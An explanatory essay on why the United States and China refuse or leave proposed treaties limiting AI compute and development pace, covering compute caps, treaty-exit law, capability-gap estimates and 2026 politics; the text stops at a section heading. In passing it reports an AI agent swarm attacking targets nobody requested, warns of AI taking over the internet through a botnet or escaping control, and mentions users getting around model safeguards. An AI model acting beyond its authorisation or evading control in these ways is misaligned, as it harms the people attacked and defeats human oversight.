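# Why states refuse or leave agreements to limit AI compute and development

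## What an AI limit would restrict, and how a state can refuse or leave one

An international limit on artificial intelligence would be an agreement by states to restrict the computing power used for AI, or to slow the rate at which AI systems improve. Researchers have drafted several such agreements. They usually argue that AI far more capable than people could escape human control, and that nobody will slow down alone while everyone else continues. Opponents answer that a limit would forgo much of what AI could do for the economy, and that a country ahead in the technology would be giving up its lead. As of December 2026, no governments are known to have agreed to a binding international limit on AI computing or development.

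The two states that matter most are the United States, the leader in AI, and China, the follower closest behind it. A limit without either of them would restrain very little. Why states refuse or leave such limits therefore depends largely on what the United States and China each expect the other to do.

### Why proposals fix on computing power

Developers train a modern AI model by running huge quantities of data through a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the results improve. This takes specialised chips, good data, clever algorithms and skilled people, but only the chips are easy to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for a verifiable treaty on that fact. AI chips are expensive, few firms can make them, and a leading model needs thousands. They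 also use a lot of electricity, which is hard to hide. Algorithms are harder to track because people can store them in a file or remember them.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation a second without stopping, they would need about 80 million years to do that many.

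What makes the quantity attractive to treaty drafters is that it breaks down into things an inspector can observe:

training compute ≈ number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running time

Someone who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they have run can calculate the most compute that training there could have used, without reading the developer's code.

The weakness of a compute limit is that the same number of FLOP can train a more capable model each year. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a compute cap (an agreed upper limit on training compute) and points out that even if it were below what companies commonly use, progress would continue because data and algorithms would keep improving. Epoch AI's estimates support this. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of GPT-4's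 total, and scored well above GPT-4 on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. A compute cap by itself is therefore a form of pacing, which slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. The cap also becomes less restrictive over time unless the parties keep lowering it, which gives them a new reason for dispute every few years.

### What a treaty could cap

The most direct option is to cap the compute used in any single training run. Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

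A cap on chip stocks would limit how many chips a state or company may own, or how many it may own out of inspectors' sight. The same draft sets the second limit at 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Even if 16 hidden H100s each managed 10¹⁵ operations a second without a break, which is a generous assumption, they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the prohibition looks fairly safe from small hidden clusters. The lower threshold is much easier to evade, since at that rate the same chips would pass 10²² FLOP in about a week.

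Another option is to cap the megawatts available to AI data centres, whose power lines and cooling plant are visible from outside. However, power use is a poor guide to whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers with an old one. Scher and colleagues use power consumption only as a clue for finding undeclared chips.

The last option is to limit how fast or how far developers let AI systems do the research that produces their successors. *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of an essay by the Oxford researcher Robert Trager, includes strict oversight of such self-improvement among the standards that a proposed international body would set. This kind of limit addresses the gap that a compute cap leaves open, but it is also the hardest to check because it requires measuring research. Scher and colleagues would enforce their own proposed ban on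 certain AI research through legal prohibitions, interviews and whistleblowers.

Whether the United States or China gives up more depends on what the agreement limits. An equal ceiling on chips or electricity most restricts the country that has, or could soon have, the most. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, an equal hardware cap would take away an American advantage. A limit on research would affect a different advantage.

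### Where things stand in December 2026

In September, Washington and Beijing set up a dialogue to "exchange views" on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November, Bessent announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither step covers training compute or the pace of development. Trager (2026) saw very little hope of a binding treaty on pace for now, in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs* dated 3 December.

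### How far China trails

The capability gap is the number of months by which the follower's best models trail the leader's. It roughly measures how much the leader has to lose. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

Published estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones range from about three months to more than a year. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a low of four and a high of 14, and Finke's analysis of July 2026 adopts the seven-month figure. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The shortest estimate comes from a calculation by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, described in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). On 3 December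 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) and was 93 days behind the best closed models on public sale. President Trump gave the longest estimate, telling reporters in September that the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The estimates differ partly because they compare different things. Raschka compares open models with closed ones, while Epoch AI's seven-month figure compares countries. The two comparisons overlap because the best open models are now Chinese, but an open-weight ranking leaves out closed Chinese models. Epoch AI also tracks the gap between open and closed models, and puts it at four months on average since January 2026. None of these measures covers unreleased models, so the true gap between the two countries'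 laboratories could be wider or narrower than all of them.

The choice of test matters about as much. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, on purpose or by accident, to questions they have seen. The gap also varies by subject. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found an earlier Chinese model significantly below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks, the sort of ability a defence ministry cares about most.

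The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka takes an open model's score and finds the date when a closed model first matched it. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day of its release. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither the model nor its score had changed, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Averaging over three years smooths this out but includes conditions that no longer hold.

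Three to eight months seems a fair estimate of the lead in 2026. Because the range is so wide, a government deciding whether to accept a limit cannot be very confident how large a lead it would be risking. A president who believes the lead is a year or more will think there is more to protect than Epoch's figures suggest.

### Ways of refusing and leaving

A state that dislikes a limit has several ways to escape it, and they differ mainly in how much the state admits to.

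Refusal means declining to negotiate, sign or ratify an agreement. Trump came close to refusing in advance on 19 November 2026, when he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*). Withdrawal means openly leaving a treaty by the procedure it provides, usually with a notice period between announcing the exit and being free of the obligations. The United States gave notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001 and left in June 2002.

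A state that suspends a treaty stops carrying out some or all of its obligations but formally remains a party, as Russia did in 2023 with New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Parties can also let a treaty expire without replacing it, which is how New START ended in February 2026. A violation is a breach by a state that claims to be complying. For example, the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons but kept developing them in secret.

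The other parties know in advance when a state will withdraw or an agreement will lapse, but they get no such warning of a violation. In AI, where the follower may be only a few months behind the leader, that warning could matter more than how the law classifies the exit.

The effect of a withdrawal also depends on the number of parties. Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* that one side's withdrawal from a two-party treaty ends it for both, whereas a treaty among many states normally stays in force for those that remain. An AI limit with a hundred members would legally stay in force after an American exit, but China might stop observing it.

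### What the law says when the treaty is silent

States can write almost any exit rule into a treaty. If they write none, the default rules come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China is a party to the convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, although American officials accept much of it as customary law, meaning rules that bind states through general practice.

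Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave a treaty either as the treaty provides or at any time with the consent of all the other parties. Under Article 56, a state has a right to leave a treaty with no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

Article 56 was a compromise, according to Helfer's account of the drafting. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, who was preparing the text for the UN's International Law Commission, proposed sorting treaties by type. His proposal would have let states leave alliances and agreements on technical cooperation, but disarmament treaties would have continued indefinitely. The drafters could not agree on which treaties belonged in each group, so they kept vaguer wording about the parties' intent and the nature of the treaty.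 A compute cap resembles disarmament more than technical cooperation, so a state trying to leave one that lacked an exit clause would probably have a weak case. The twelve months' notice is also longer than the average American lead in Epoch's data, so a leader that kept to the cap while it waited could lose its whole lead to a rival that did not.

Article 60 covers a material breach by another party, which means either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured side may then terminate or suspend the treaty. In a treaty with more parties, termination needs the unanimous agreement of all the others, but any of them may suspend its own obligations if the treaty is one where a single state's breach radically changes everyone's position. Arms limits are the standard example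 of such a treaty, and a cap on AI training would very likely be another. A state that suspects hidden training but cannot prove it has no clear ground under Article 60. States that merely want to leave also have a reason to claim they suspect hidden training.

A fundamental change of circumstances, under Article 62, is the narrowest way out. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. Finke suggests that the most likely trigger would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. It is doubtful that this would pass the test, because people who write about AI treaties already foresee it. The International Court of Justice applied the test strictly in 1997, when it refused to let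 Hungary out of a dam treaty partly because advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen.

How much these legal rules would restrain a great power is uncertain. Helfer notes that a state that leaves without following the exit rules legally remains a party, possibly one in breach. But unless the signatories can physically halt each other's AI development, Finke expects that the main reason to comply would be to avoid damage to a state's reputation. The law would then matter mostly because it affects whether other governments see a departure as legitimate.

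### Why the evidence is indirect

No state has left a binding AI limit, because none has existed. Researchers can study refusals through what governments have said and signed, though public reasons are not always the real ones. Evidence on withdrawal has to be indirect, drawn from game theory, arms treaties that states rejected or abandoned, and statistics on treaty exits in general. Experiments, surveys and wargames show how people choose when a rival might cheat, though the participants usually have far less at stake than a government would. Studies of verification examine whether the fear of cheating is justified, and draft treaties show which reasons for leaving their writers expected and tried to remove.

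## Why the United States has refused limits on AI development

In February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, France hosted an AI summit in Paris and invited the governments present to sign a joint statement of broad aims. The statement was not binding and set no limits on AI. About 60 national governments signed it, including China's, but the United States and Britain did not.

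The US government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, an English legal magazine. The closest thing to an explanation is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, transcribed in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). Vance said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He said the United States led in AI and would protect that advantage by building the most powerful systems at home on American chips. He wanted international rules that would help developers create AI, and he complained at some length about European Union laws on online content and data protection.

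Britain refused to sign the same statement for nearly the opposite reason: the United States apparently objected that it leaned towards regulation, while Britain said it was too thin. A government spokesperson said, in BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, that Britain agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The minister Baroness Twycross repeated this almost word for word in a letter to another peer five months later (Twycross (2025)). Downing Street added that the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC that he could not pinpoint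 what in the statement the government disagreed with. A refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence of a state's motive, and so is China's signature, because signing placed no burden on China.

The American position hardened that September. At a UN Security Council debate on AI, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of the technology. Yet in the same week Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using AI for verification. His administration evidently objected to giving an international body authority over AI, rather than to arms control or verification as such.

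### September 2026

A year later the pressure for a limit came from inside the American AI industry. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to pace development, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents then carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in what people in the field call the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, resigned in public. In his announcement, reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

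Four days after that, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And within six to twelve months, a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

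His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Anthropic committed to this step alone. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that this would need an exemption from American antitrust law, because competitors who agree to hold back a product risk prosecution. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

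Amodei's rivals responded to his plan more favorably than expected. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to match the evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated support. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk had not named any policy. The companies agreed that slower development would be safer, but they had not agreed on terms to offer Beijing.

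Trump answered within a day. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes him as telling reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He also said that guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. By Monday he was calling the campaign a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The same day he telephoned a conference where Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was speaking, and told the audience that the danger was "a hoax".

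Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month gave Trump a chance to test the last step of the plan. Some American lawmakers and experts hoped for a breakthrough on AI. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had not spent much time on it, and the White House announced only the channel for reporting incidents. On 26 September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his explanation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

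This is the clearest statement on record of a leader's reason for refusing, though it is less certain what he was refusing. Trump had just said that he would "rather not integrate", which suggests he meant pooling technology, and a mutual cap would not require that. But a cap that inspectors could verify would require opening data centres at least partly to the other side, and he would probably object to that too.

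### The condition in Amodei's plan

Despite their public quarrel, Amodei and the president both hold that the United States must stay ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei agreeing with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, because projects tied to the Communist Party could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei therefore limits his own proposal, arguing that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their companies' lead, or China will pass them.

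The condition is simple enough to write down. Suppose that the American lead is *L* months and that a slowdown delays American companies by *d* months in reaching some dangerous level of capability. If China carries on at its old speed, the United States gets there first only while

*d* < *L*

Epoch AI estimates that the United States leads in AI by an average of seven months, so a slowdown would have to delay US development by less than that to preserve the lead. Amodei's essay says that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk, but that is longer than the lead.

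One way to close the shortfall is that American restraint might slow China too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American companies have less capable models, Chinese companies have less to draw on. If each month of American delay cost China a fraction *s* of a month, the condition would relax to *d* < *L* / (1 − *s*), where *d* is the delay and *L* is the American lead. If *s* were a half, a seven-month lead would permit a delay of up to fourteen months. That value of *s* is only illustrative, and the true figure could be much lower.

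*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei wants to lengthen the US lead over China by restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stopping smuggling, blocking Chinese access to data centres over the internet, and protecting models from theft. He thinks these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. But he describes a catastrophe six to twelve months away, so most of the extra time to slow down would come after the period that worries him most.

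The remaining possibility is that China slows as well. Amodei wants any agreement either to have strong verification or to be narrow enough that cheating would bring no decisive military advantage. His options include bans on particular dangerous uses of AI, joint testing for acute risks, a global standards body and, most ambitiously, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Infobae reports that he compares the speed limit to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles in the 1970s, and considers it only just possible. He thinks a limit on the overall rate of development would be much harder because the incentive to defect could be enormous.

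Distrust of China was not new for Dario Amodei. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing. According to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026), he still thought in January 2026 that slowing down was basically impossible, since autocracies would go on regardless. By September he thought the danger was greater. Although he is only one executive, this is useful evidence about refusal in general, because greater fear of the technology moved him from "impossible" to "up to a point" while he remained just as afraid of China. In Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and wanted coordination with China while "holding the line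 on export controls".

Bauschard objects that Amodei describes AI in two different ways, as a technology that might escape human control when he writes about safety and as an obedient weapon of whichever government owns it when he writes about China. Bauschard also thinks an overwhelming American lead could itself be dangerous, since Beijing might move against Taiwan or the American AI effort while it still had the chance. He has a point, but the two descriptions can be reconciled. A government could reasonably fear both a rival's obedient AI and disobedient AI built by anyone, and would then have to decide which it feared more.

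A harder problem is that, under the plan, China would slow down while the United States tightened the controls that keep China behind. Chinese state media called the essay a plan for containment. The best-known American proposal for restraint thus contains the same demand as Trump's refusal, that the United States stay ahead.

### The reasons on record

The reason American officials give most often for refusing limits is that they want to keep the country's lead in AI. The Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026) plays clips of Bessent saying he wants to keep the American lead and of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The American lead in hardware is large. Kumari cites a White House report that puts the American share of the world's computing power at 74%.

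Critics reply that "the lead" is vague. Bauschard points out that one country could have the best model while the other has more robots, more factories using AI or better cyber defences, and he asks which of these advantages would decide a war. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that the next round of American safety rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1% burden, and it notes that most people who want a full pause want China to pause too. This answers the claim that domestic safety rules would lose the race reasonably well, but it does little to defend a compute cap, which would have to burden the leader by far more than 1% to be worth having.

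Doubt that China would comply is less prominent in the official record than one might expect. It was Amodei, an advocate of pacing, who spelled it out in September. Trump did warn that a slowdown could let China overtake the United States, but after the summit he spoke about not cooperating while ahead and did not mention cheating. Better inspection could address a government's fear of being cheated, but not its wish to keep its lead even if the other side is honest. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepted before the September talks that mistrust might make them look like "a fool's errand", but thought it more foolish not to find out.

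Trump also denies that the danger exists. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he told Huang's audience, and he has likened the warnings to climate change, which he also calls a hoax. Huang, whose company sells the chips that a cap would restrict, considers the risks overblown. Many of the people who build AI systems disagree. OpenAI's chief scientist said that no laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, well enough to keep scaling at full speed. Garekar recounts that in June 2026 the administration banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export-control law because it had no AI safety law. The administration therefore seems to dismiss the risk of AI taking over while accepting that people could misuse it.

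The economic case against limits predates the dispute over pacing. Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI oversight, and six months later his government published a plan for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny. Vance told the Paris summit that the United States would probably receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion expected to be spent on AI worldwide in 2028. President Macron said there that he too favoured cutting red tape but that people would not trust AI without regulation, according to DW. A government moved mainly by growth would dislike a cap even if China accepted and obeyed the same one, because it would still lose output. Amodei argues, however, that progress under pacing would "still seem fast".

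Vance's speech, Kratsios's statement at the UN and Trump's attack on "globalist regulation" in November 2026 all expressed hostility to international regulators. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has argued the opposite, warning the General Assembly in September 2026 that development "without accountability" could endanger the world. But the American objection applies only to limits that an international body would oversee. Washington and Beijing could agree on a cap and check it with their own inspectors, as the Americans and Soviets did with missiles, without giving any UN body power over them.

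The last reason is suspicion of the AI companies, which Vance expressed in Paris in his remark about incumbents. In September 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said that Amodei's proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", in which established firms shape the rules to keep newer ones out. He added that AI companies faced huge legal liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that a company frightened by its own models could slow down without "anyone else's permission". That is true of a single company but much less true of several acting together, which is why Amodei asked for the antitrust exemption.

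People who want more regulation are also suspicious of Anthropic's proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Karpf agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. Infobae similarly complains that the only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to let others monitor it, while every actual slowdown in the plan depended on somebody else. Amodei can reply that the evaluators may publish unfavourable findings without Anthropic's editorial control, which would be an odd offer if the essay were only marketing, though it does not show that Anthropic would give up its position in the race.

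### Support inside the United States

Not everyone in the United States agreed with Trump's refusal. The employees who signed the July letter wanted AI development to be paced internationally, according to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and has published its own plan for an international slowdown. The group now thinks the United States might do better to regulate at home first and extend the rules abroad later. The United States would then not have to wait for China, but it would again face the question of how far a leading country can slow down alone. The Center for American Progress wanted American negotiators to discuss the speed of AI development directly with China, but conceded that nobody should expect a treaty from one meeting.

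Congress was divided. Less than seven weeks before the midterm elections, Garekar found leaders of both parties willing to say that something should be done, but without a firm plan for doing it. By November the White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI), which Amodei says advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration was evidently willing to accept outside checks on American companies, but these fall far short of a limit agreed with China.

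### How far the stated reasons can be trusted

Public statements show which arguments an administration is willing to be held to, but they are poor evidence of which argument decided its policy, because politicians choose reasons that will persuade. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies have used the threat of China since about 2018 to argue for lighter regulation, military contracts and export controls. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win "the AI War". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. An official who mainly wants growth, or mainly dislikes regulation,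 therefore has good reason to talk about China.

The reasons given for opposing a slowdown also conflict. David Sacks suspected that the companies wanted rules that would entrench them. In the same few days, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". A slowdown could not both entrench Anthropic and bankrupt it. Yet both men opposed the slowdown, which suggests that neither was relying much on his account of the companies' interests.

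The wish to keep the lead looks like a better explanation for the American refusal to cooperate than fear of cheating. Vance expressed that wish in a 2025 speech, and Trump did so in remarks before and after he met Xi, to quite different audiences. But it comes with the claim that there is no danger, and someone who sees no danger has no reason to give up any lead. A serious Chinese offer of an equal cap, with inspectors, would help to distinguish the motives, since an administration worried mainly about cheating would at least have to discuss it. As far as is publicly known, Beijing has not made such an offer.

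## Why China has rejected calls to slow AI, and what both powers accept

China's response to Amodei's plan helps explain why Beijing has not offered Washington an equal cap. Officials, state newspapers and scholars criticised the plan within days. Their reasons partly overlapped, but only the officials spoke for the government.

### What officials, newspapers and scholars said

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked about the essay on 14 September 2026. He said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only get in the way of governing AI, and that everyone should promote AI's "open and inclusive development" (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026)). He did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did, and he had no American offer to respond to, since Trump had already dismissed the idea.

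Beijing's suspicion of American motives evidently did not begin with Amodei. Two other ministries expressed it more bluntly, and neither was replying to him. On 9 September, three days before he published his essay, the commerce ministry accused the United States of "seeking to monopolize computing power", according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*. The ministry was rejecting an American charge that Chinese companies were distilling American models, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*.

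The Global Times, a nationalist tabloid under the Communist Party's main newspaper, made the fuller argument. Its 13 September commentary, *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), described the plan as strangling China first to open up a gap, and only then negotiating a joint slowdown, with conditions. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quoted the tabloid's English phrase for this, a "Cold War playbook". The wording is hostile, but the order is about right, since Amodei wanted tighter chip controls immediately and put coordination with China last.

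China Daily, the government's English-language newspaper, likened the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But it also wanted the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, judged Amodei's motives less harshly than his old newspaper did. Hu (2026), in *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*, accepted that Amodei wanted to reduce the danger, but thought he also wanted the slowdown to cage Chinese AI. Hu reasoned that AI is still part of geopolitics and not the other way round, so people should judge a slowdown by what Washington could do with it.

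Among scholars, Xin Qiang of Fudan University in Shanghai came closest to stating a general principle, that governance should not become a tool "to lock in existing technological advantages" (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, said that American companies all "want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Both men were speaking to the Global Times, which is unlikely to quote experts who disagree with it, so their agreement with its commentary is weak evidence of what Chinese experts as a whole think.

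Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a longer analysis published in June, examines whether a pause could work. It responds to an earlier Anthropic report, which proposed that leading laboratories in several countries pause together if each could check on the others. The Fudan analysts doubted that they could, because a company can train a model covertly in a private data centre, whereas missile silos are visible from outside. They also expected models to pass through several generations while diplomats were still negotiating, and thousands of start-ups and university laboratories to remain outside any deal. They noted that eight American technology companies had agreed in May to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, which makes American work harder to monitor. Some analysts in China therefore also fear cheating, in their case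 by the United States.

### When a cap would freeze the gap

China objects that a state that accepts a limit while it is behind may stay behind. That depends on the kind of limit.

Suppose both countries' AI improves at the same speed *v*, and China trails by *L* months. The difference in capability is then *v* × *L*. If both sides agree to slow down to a fraction *k* of their old speed, that difference stays exactly where it was, but China now needs longer to cover it:

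new gap in months = *L* / *k*

If China is seven months behind and both countries slow to half speed, the gap would grow to fourteen months even if neither side cheated. A speed limit of the sort Amodei suggested would therefore extend the leader's advantage in time, as the Chinese critics say, at least while the limit lasts.

A ceiling that stopped both countries at the same level of capability would let the follower catch up while the leader waited. A limit on chips could erase the United States' advantage in hardware if quotas were equal, or preserve it if each country were held to its current stock. Japan objected to a similar disadvantage in the 1930s, under naval treaties that allowed it fewer battleships than Britain or the United States.

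The lock-in argument is a good reason to refuse some limits, but not all of them. Chinese commentators had little reason to make that distinction in September, because nobody in authority in Washington was proposing the same limit for both countries.

A government that expected to fall further behind would want to settle before its position got worse, while one that expected to catch up would rather wait. Chinese commentary in September mostly suggested that Beijing expects to catch up. Hu said Chinese models were "3 to 6 months" behind and much cheaper, and Qi cited Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found a difference of only 2.7% in performance between the two countries' best models. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, also said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks (VOA). The Chinese statements are weak evidence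 of what Beijing believes, though, because state media would be unlikely to report that the export controls were working.

### The chip rules of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on remote use of some advanced chips and servers. Without such controls, a company that cannot buy the best chips can rent time on them from a data centre in another country. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, and the next round of the two countries' AI dialogue was due eight days after that.

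The timing suited the Chinese argument, because closing off remote access was one of the measures Amodei had asked for, and Beijing could see the first half of his plan going ahead without the second. Like a compute cap, the rules reduce the number of chips on which Chinese developers can train. China is therefore already subject to a kind of compute limit, one that it never agreed to and that does not bind the United States. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in September what cooperation on safety "exactly" looks like if Washington also restricts China's access to computing power. One possible answer is that the United States could relax its controls in return for a cap that binds both sides, but Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that it would keep restricting sales of advanced chips.

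However, the rules are weak evidence that Washington wants to use a slowdown to trap China, since Trump opposes a slowdown. The United States had been restricting chip sales to China for years before the White House had to consider pacing AI development, and it allows some sales under licence, such as those of Nvidia's H200 processors. The rules do show that the administration wants to keep its lead whether or not there is a deal.

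Anthropic was more explicit in a paper it published in May 2026, during Trump's visit to China. It argued that the United States could lock in a lasting advantage through 2028 if it closed the loopholes in its controls, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026). Xin's phrase about locking in advantages is therefore close to a fair description of the company's stated aim.

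The American reply is that China wants the same thing. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that the Communist Party does not seek coexistence in technology but "run-the-table dominance" (Chhabra (2025)). He described a strategy to free China from foreign supplies while making the rest of the world depend on Chinese ones. If he is right, relaxing the controls would strengthen a rival without making it more willing to slow AI development. Chhabra's employer competes with Chinese laboratories, which is a reason for caution, but his accusation is nearly the mirror image of Chen Yixin's. Lee thinks each government mainly wants to stop the other from gaining a chokepoint over it.

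Bessent gave a milder official answer in a speech on 10 November. He said that two major countries could combine competition with "responsible leadership", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On this view, chip controls can continue alongside talks about risk. That seems to have been true of modest talks, since Xi still met Trump three days after the new rules came out. It would be much harder in negotiations over a compute cap, where chips are the subject.

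### Chinese worries about AI

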